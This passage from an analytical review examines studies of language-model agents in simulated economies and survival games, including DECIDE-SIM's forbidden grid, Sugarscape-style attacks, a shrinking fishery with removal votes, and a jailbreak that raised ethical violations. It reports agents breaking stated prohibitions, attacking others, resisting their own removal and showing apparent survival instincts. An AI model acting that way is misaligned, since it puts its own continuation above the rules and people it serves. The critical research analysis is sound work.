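Several studies let models choose how much to work but change something other than wealth. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B agents choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week under different taxes. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asks models how much money would compensate a user for lost time and other inconveniences. The amounts changed most when the prompt was in a language other than English, and these changes didn't follow differences in the cost of living.

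*EconAgent* (2023) has a problem like Dubedy's. An agent that didn't work the previous month reads that it "became unemployed and had no income", and is then invited to take a job. The researchers wrote this to make the agent more inclined to work. If it then works more, the cause could be its lack of income or the invitation.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. It simulated a Nepalese town with 100 agents, mostly run by Qwen3.8-27B, that could work shifts, run businesses and buy food. In nine runs, 20 agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees. Almost two simulated weeks later, the recipients still had 96.7% of the extra money. Two estimates put their additional spending at 3 to 4% of the gift, compared with 20 to 50% for human households.

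Regmi and colleagues didn't report hours worked, but lower earnings among recipients would also have narrowed the wealth gap between them and the other agents. The gap narrowed by only about 3%, so there is little sign that recipients worked less. People wouldn't necessarily work less within two weeks either, and the agents may have had little use for the money.

*S²-MAS* (2026) isolated the effect of income well by comparing two simulated futures for each household that differed only in a tax cut. One of its models, with 9 billion parameters, spent less when it received the extra money, even though it predicted individual households' spending better than a smaller version did. Predicting spending accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will respond sensibly to a windfall.

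*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, including new ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict what real American households had reported in surveys. The tasks included spending after stimulus payments, reservation wages and preferred hours. On numerical tasks where a policy or other outside event had affected the household, Fable 5.1's errors were 13.6% smaller than those of a simple forecast that assumed no response. This shows modest skill at predicting how people respond to changes in their circumstances. The benchmark doesn't measure what the models would choose, but it helps interpret their choices when they are told they are rich or poor, because playing a poor person accurately requires some of the same knowledge.

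The missing test of the income effect, in which only a worker's unearned income changes, could be compared with human data. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a study of Swedish lottery winners, who reduced their earnings by roughly 10 cents for each dollar of unearned income. At that rate, a worker earning $20 an hour who began to receive an extra $400 a week would work about two fewer hours a week. The simple utility function used earlier to illustrate the income effect implied a cut of ten hours, so a language model that solved the textbook problem would reduce its hours by more than real winners do.

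## Simulated survival with scarce or plentiful resources

In a survival simulation, a language model chooses the actions of each character, or agent, and a program tracks the agent's supply of energy or food. After each turn, the program subtracts what the agent has used and writes the new total into the next prompt. An agent whose supply reaches zero drops out, whereas a model that is only told it has 493 rupees can't run out of them. Agents also draw on the same sources, so one that takes too much can leave another with nothing.

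The supplies are only numbers in a prompt, and nothing happens to the model when its agent "dies". Simulated scarcity also lowers the number in the agent's prompt, increases how much more it needs to last until the end, and makes its competitors needier, all at the same time. Any of these changes could affect its choices.

### DECIDE-SIM: a shared battery and a forbidden grid

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which four copies of one model try to keep their power above zero for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power a turn and needs 12.5 units to last. It can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, give power to another agent, talk, wait or move between rooms. It can also tap a city grid for 10 units. According to the prompt, the grid powers hospitals and homes, and tapping it is "a major ethical violation."

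At the high resource level, each agent starts with 30 units and the battery holds another 30. Both figures are 15 at the medium level and 10 at the low level. Agents need extra power only at the low level, where each is 2.5 units short. The battery then holds exactly enough for all four agents, so no agent ever has to use the grid.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models from 2024 and early 2025, ten times at each level. They count 570 runs, including the guilt experiment described below. The table gives the average number of times per run that the four agents tapped the grid, and the percentage of agents that survived at the low level. Nearly all agents survived at the other levels.

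| Model | High | Medium | Low | Survival at low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
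| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Mohammadi and Yavari describe three types of behaviour. They call Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B "ethical" because these models hardly ever tapped the grid. They call Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B "exploitative". These models tapped it about 20 to 27 times per run even at the high resource level. "Context-dependent" models tap more when power is scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B is also the clearest example of this type, and Mohammadi and Yavari acknowledge that the types overlap. The five models in the middle of the table fit none of the types well, because they tapped the grid a moderate number of times and didn't change significantly with the resource level.

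Fewer than half of the ethical models' agents survived at the low level. The published totals imply that these agents nearly always emptied the battery, so there was enough power for all four, but some took more than their share. Haiku's agents also drained the battery at the high level, where they had no use for the power.

### Sharing and simulated guilt

Agents almost never gave each other power at any level. Seven of the eleven models made no transfers at the high level, nine made none at the medium level and eight made none at the low level. GPT-4o mini gave most often at the low level, but only 1.6 times per run.

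The lack of sharing at the high and medium levels isn't evidence of selfishness, because every agent already had enough. At the low level, an agent that had drawn 5 units from the battery could have saved another by giving it the spare 2.5. But the two agents first had to meet in the same room, and the prompt included a warning that every turn spent talking "costs you precious power." That warning makes it hard to treat the lack of sharing as the models' default.

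Mohammadi and Yavari then added simulated guilt to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each tap raised a counter called cortisol, which fell over the following turns. While the counter was high, the agent's prompt included a statement that it felt guilty and had "an impulse to rectify my mistake." A second counter produced a message of satisfaction after agents shared power or met.

At the low level, taps fell from 36.0 to 8.2 per run for Gemini and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen. When the agents also kept a written memory of each violation, taps fell further, to 5.7 for Gemini and 3.9 for Qwen. The guilt message mattered most, since Gemini still tapped 33.1 times per run with only the satisfaction message.

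Gemini's taps fell from 69% of turns to 15%, a relative drop of about 77%. Mohammadi and Yavari report this as a reduction of up to 54%, which is the difference in percentage points. They also report that cooperative behaviour rose by more than 1,000%. Most of that increase was in messages and invitations, which rose from 0.2 to 10.9 per run for Gemini, while its transfers of power rose from none to 2.3.

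The counters may be unnecessary. In another version, the prompt only described the guilt and satisfaction in advance. Gemini tapped 8.5 times at the low level, almost the same as with the counters, though Qwen tapped 20.8 times. At the high level, the description reduced both models' tapping more than the counters did. Telling an agent that it feels guilty and wants to make amends is close to giving it an instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model can develop something like a conscience.

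### Sharing, attacking and settling on a grid

The DECIDE-SIM prompt makes survival the agent's "primary goal", but Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal in most experiments. They based their simulation on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and reaching an energy source adds 50. An agent can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

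When energy was plentiful and the population was capped at 60, GPT-4o's agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini's agents often tried to reproduce but shared little. In a world with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini's agents settled down once they were well supplied and the population had reached its limit, but GPT-4o's agents kept exploring.

Masumori and Ikegami created extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and never shared. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83% and never attacked, while GPT-4o mini and both GPT-4.1 models neither attacked nor shared.

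These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. Masumori and Ikegami also report no two-agent trials with plentiful energy, which would help show how much of the aggression came from scarcity. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a matching condition with plentiful energy as a control in a different simulation.

### Robots that starved with food left

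*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot and two humans trapped in a town. Each had 15 units of food, enough for five days, and no more would arrive. The study ran each main condition only three times and had no version with plentiful food, so it could not measure the effect of scarcity. On average, the robots died after 1.3 to 3.3 days, even though they still had 8 to 12 units of food.

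Prompts could greatly increase or reduce ethical violations. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, led to between 181 and 244 violations in models that had none without it. In a separate test, the robot started with no food and planned only its first day. DeepSeek-R1's ten plans contained 36 violations, but there were none when Chen and colleagues added an ethics prompt. The count is broad, since they classify watching a human for a chance to get extra food as spying.

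### Newer models and a shrinking fishery

A limited search found no replication of DECIDE-SIM with newer models. The closest 2026 study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. Five agents live off a shared lake and together need 35 units of fish a round. A rich lake can supply 50 a round without being depleted, but the poorest eventually supplies only 28. In some runs, the agents can propose and vote on laws, including ones that remove a member.

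In the rich lake, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the poorest lake, laws raised the figure only from zero to 2.5%. When the group began with 100 units in a common treasury, all five agents survived in ten of 40 runs in the poorest lake by redistributing the treasury, and they almost stopped proposing to remove anyone.

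Rehm also had the models vote on a fixed law that would remove one named agent. They accepted their own removal in 4% of votes when the lake was rich, 8% when it was intermediate and 34% when it was poorest. In the poorest lake, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, while a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. Rehm concludes that there is "almost no stable disposition to discover." The same notes made little difference in the rich lake, however, so the wording's effect depended on how scarce the fish were.

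*TerraLingua* (2026) also includes food-rich and food-scarce worlds, but gives each agent a set of personality traits. An agent's generosity may therefore reflect its assigned traits as well as its circumstances.

### Do the predictions for sharing and effort hold?

Hanson's theory predicts more sharing in abundance, and longer and harder work in scarcity. DECIDE-SIM can't test the first prediction well because most models shared nothing at any resource level. Qwen 2.5 72B fit the prediction when the prompt described guilt and satisfaction in advance, making 19.4 transfers per run at the high level, 9.6 at the medium level and 1.9 at the low level. Its transfers also fell as a share of the agents' combined starting power, from about 38% at the high level to 13% at the low level. But with the same prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no similar decline, making 4.5, 4.1 and 5.5 transfers at those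 three levels.

Results from the other simulations are also mixed. GPT-4o shared often when energy was plentiful and never in the two-agent trials where it wasn't, as Hanson would predict. Haiku shared in most of those two-agent trials, but there was no comparable trial with plentiful energy, so it isn't clear whether scarcity made it more or less generous. The redistribution in Rehm's treasury runs fits the prediction better, but the agents also had a practical reason to share, since the reserve could keep everyone alive.

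The two models that Masumori and Ikegami compared in the world with two patches showed opposite patterns of effort. GPT-4.1-mini settled down, which resembles the leisure that Hanson expects in abundance. GPT-4o explored instead, but Hanson also expects people to try new things when they feel safe, so his theory can accommodate both. A simpler explanation for GPT-4.1-mini's behavior is that staying still used less energy than moving, and extra energy had little use once the population limit prevented reproduction.

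In DECIDE-SIM, the exploitative models kept collecting power they could never use instead of easing off. None of these results shows how a model values free time, because resting only lowers its agent's energy use. *The Energy Society* (2026) makes effort more like human work by deducting energy for the tokens agents generate, so thinking for longer uses up the energy they need to keep running.

### A changed preference or a changed means?

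Scarcity can change what an agent does without changing what it prefers, because it can make an action more useful for survival. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to surviving and −4 to each tap of the forbidden grid. If one tap raises its chance of survival from 50% to 100%, the expected gain is 5, more than the 4 it loses by tapping, so it taps. If it will survive anyway, tapping gains it nothing, so it refrains.

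The votes in Rehm's study may have a similar explanation. An agent that always put the group first would agree to leave a poor lake but not a rich one, where its removal would save nobody. The rise from 4% to 34% is therefore not good evidence that scarcity made the models more self-sacrificing.

This explanation fits the DECIDE-SIM results less well. Extra power helps an agent survive only at the low level, where one tap each is more than enough, so at most four taps per run are useful. From the high level to the low level, the average number of taps per run rose by 11.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.6 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 7.6 for o4-mini. In all three models, more than half of the increase came between the high and medium levels, even though no agent needed extra power at either level.

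That still doesn't establish a change in preferences, because the agents may have misjudged how much power they needed. Mohammadi and Yavari quote the reasoning of a Gemini agent that had 16 units on turn 5 of 13. It needed about nine, but it called its power "dangerously low" and then tapped the grid. The simulation encourages this mistake by showing a crisis warning whenever power falls below 5. At the medium level, an agent that did nothing would see the warning near the end, even though it had enough power to finish.

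In the version with guilt and memory, Qwen averaged 3.9 taps per run at the low level, almost exactly one per agent, which suggests that it could limit itself to what survival required.

An agent may also avoid death because dying would stop it from completing its task, even when nobody has made survival a goal. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to collect a treasure, then put lethal poison in the way. GPT-4o's compliance rate fell from 100% to 33%, which they interpret as a survival instinct overriding the task. But the agents that turned back may have done so because they couldn't reach the treasure alive. Even the models that always complied moved only about 7 steps towards it, compared with 13 or 14 on a safe route, presumably because the poison killed them.

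To separate preferences from means, a researcher could give agents at each resource level a choice that doesn't affect survival, such as how to divide tokens that they can't exchange for power. If agents kept more of the tokens when power was scarce, a change in preference would be a more plausible explanation. Changing the assigned goal while keeping the supplies the same would show how much of the behaviour comes from the instruction to survive.

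### Stock survival stories

Masumori and Ikegami think that the models learned survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, which contains a lot of it. More narrowly, a model may be continuing a familiar scene, such as two desperate people with too little food. Some of the agents' messages read like dialogue from such a story, for example "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings."

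Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression without the sentence may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the sentence changed neither the rules nor the supplies, so the model may just have switched from one role to another. If there were six trials of each prompt, attacks fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without the sentence.

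*Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers some support for a persona-based explanation. It links an agent's misbehaviour when it faces dismissal to a self-preservation persona, which the researchers represent as a direction in the model's internal activity.

GPT-4o and Haiku have probably both learned from many stories about desperate survivors, yet one mostly attacked and the other mostly shared, so stock stories can't be the whole explanation. Differences in their later training may affect which kind of story a model follows. Masumori and Ikegami also report that changing "attack and kill" to "attack" made little difference in preliminary tests, so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the word "kill".

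A stronger test would keep the rules but remove the familiar story, as Cook and colleagues did when they turned the dictator game into a currency trade. The agents could manage project accounts that lose one unit a turn and close at zero. A shared budget would replace the battery, and a hospital fund they are forbidden to use would replace the grid. If o4-mini still took far more from the hospital fund than its account needed, a familiar story about survival would probably not be the cause.
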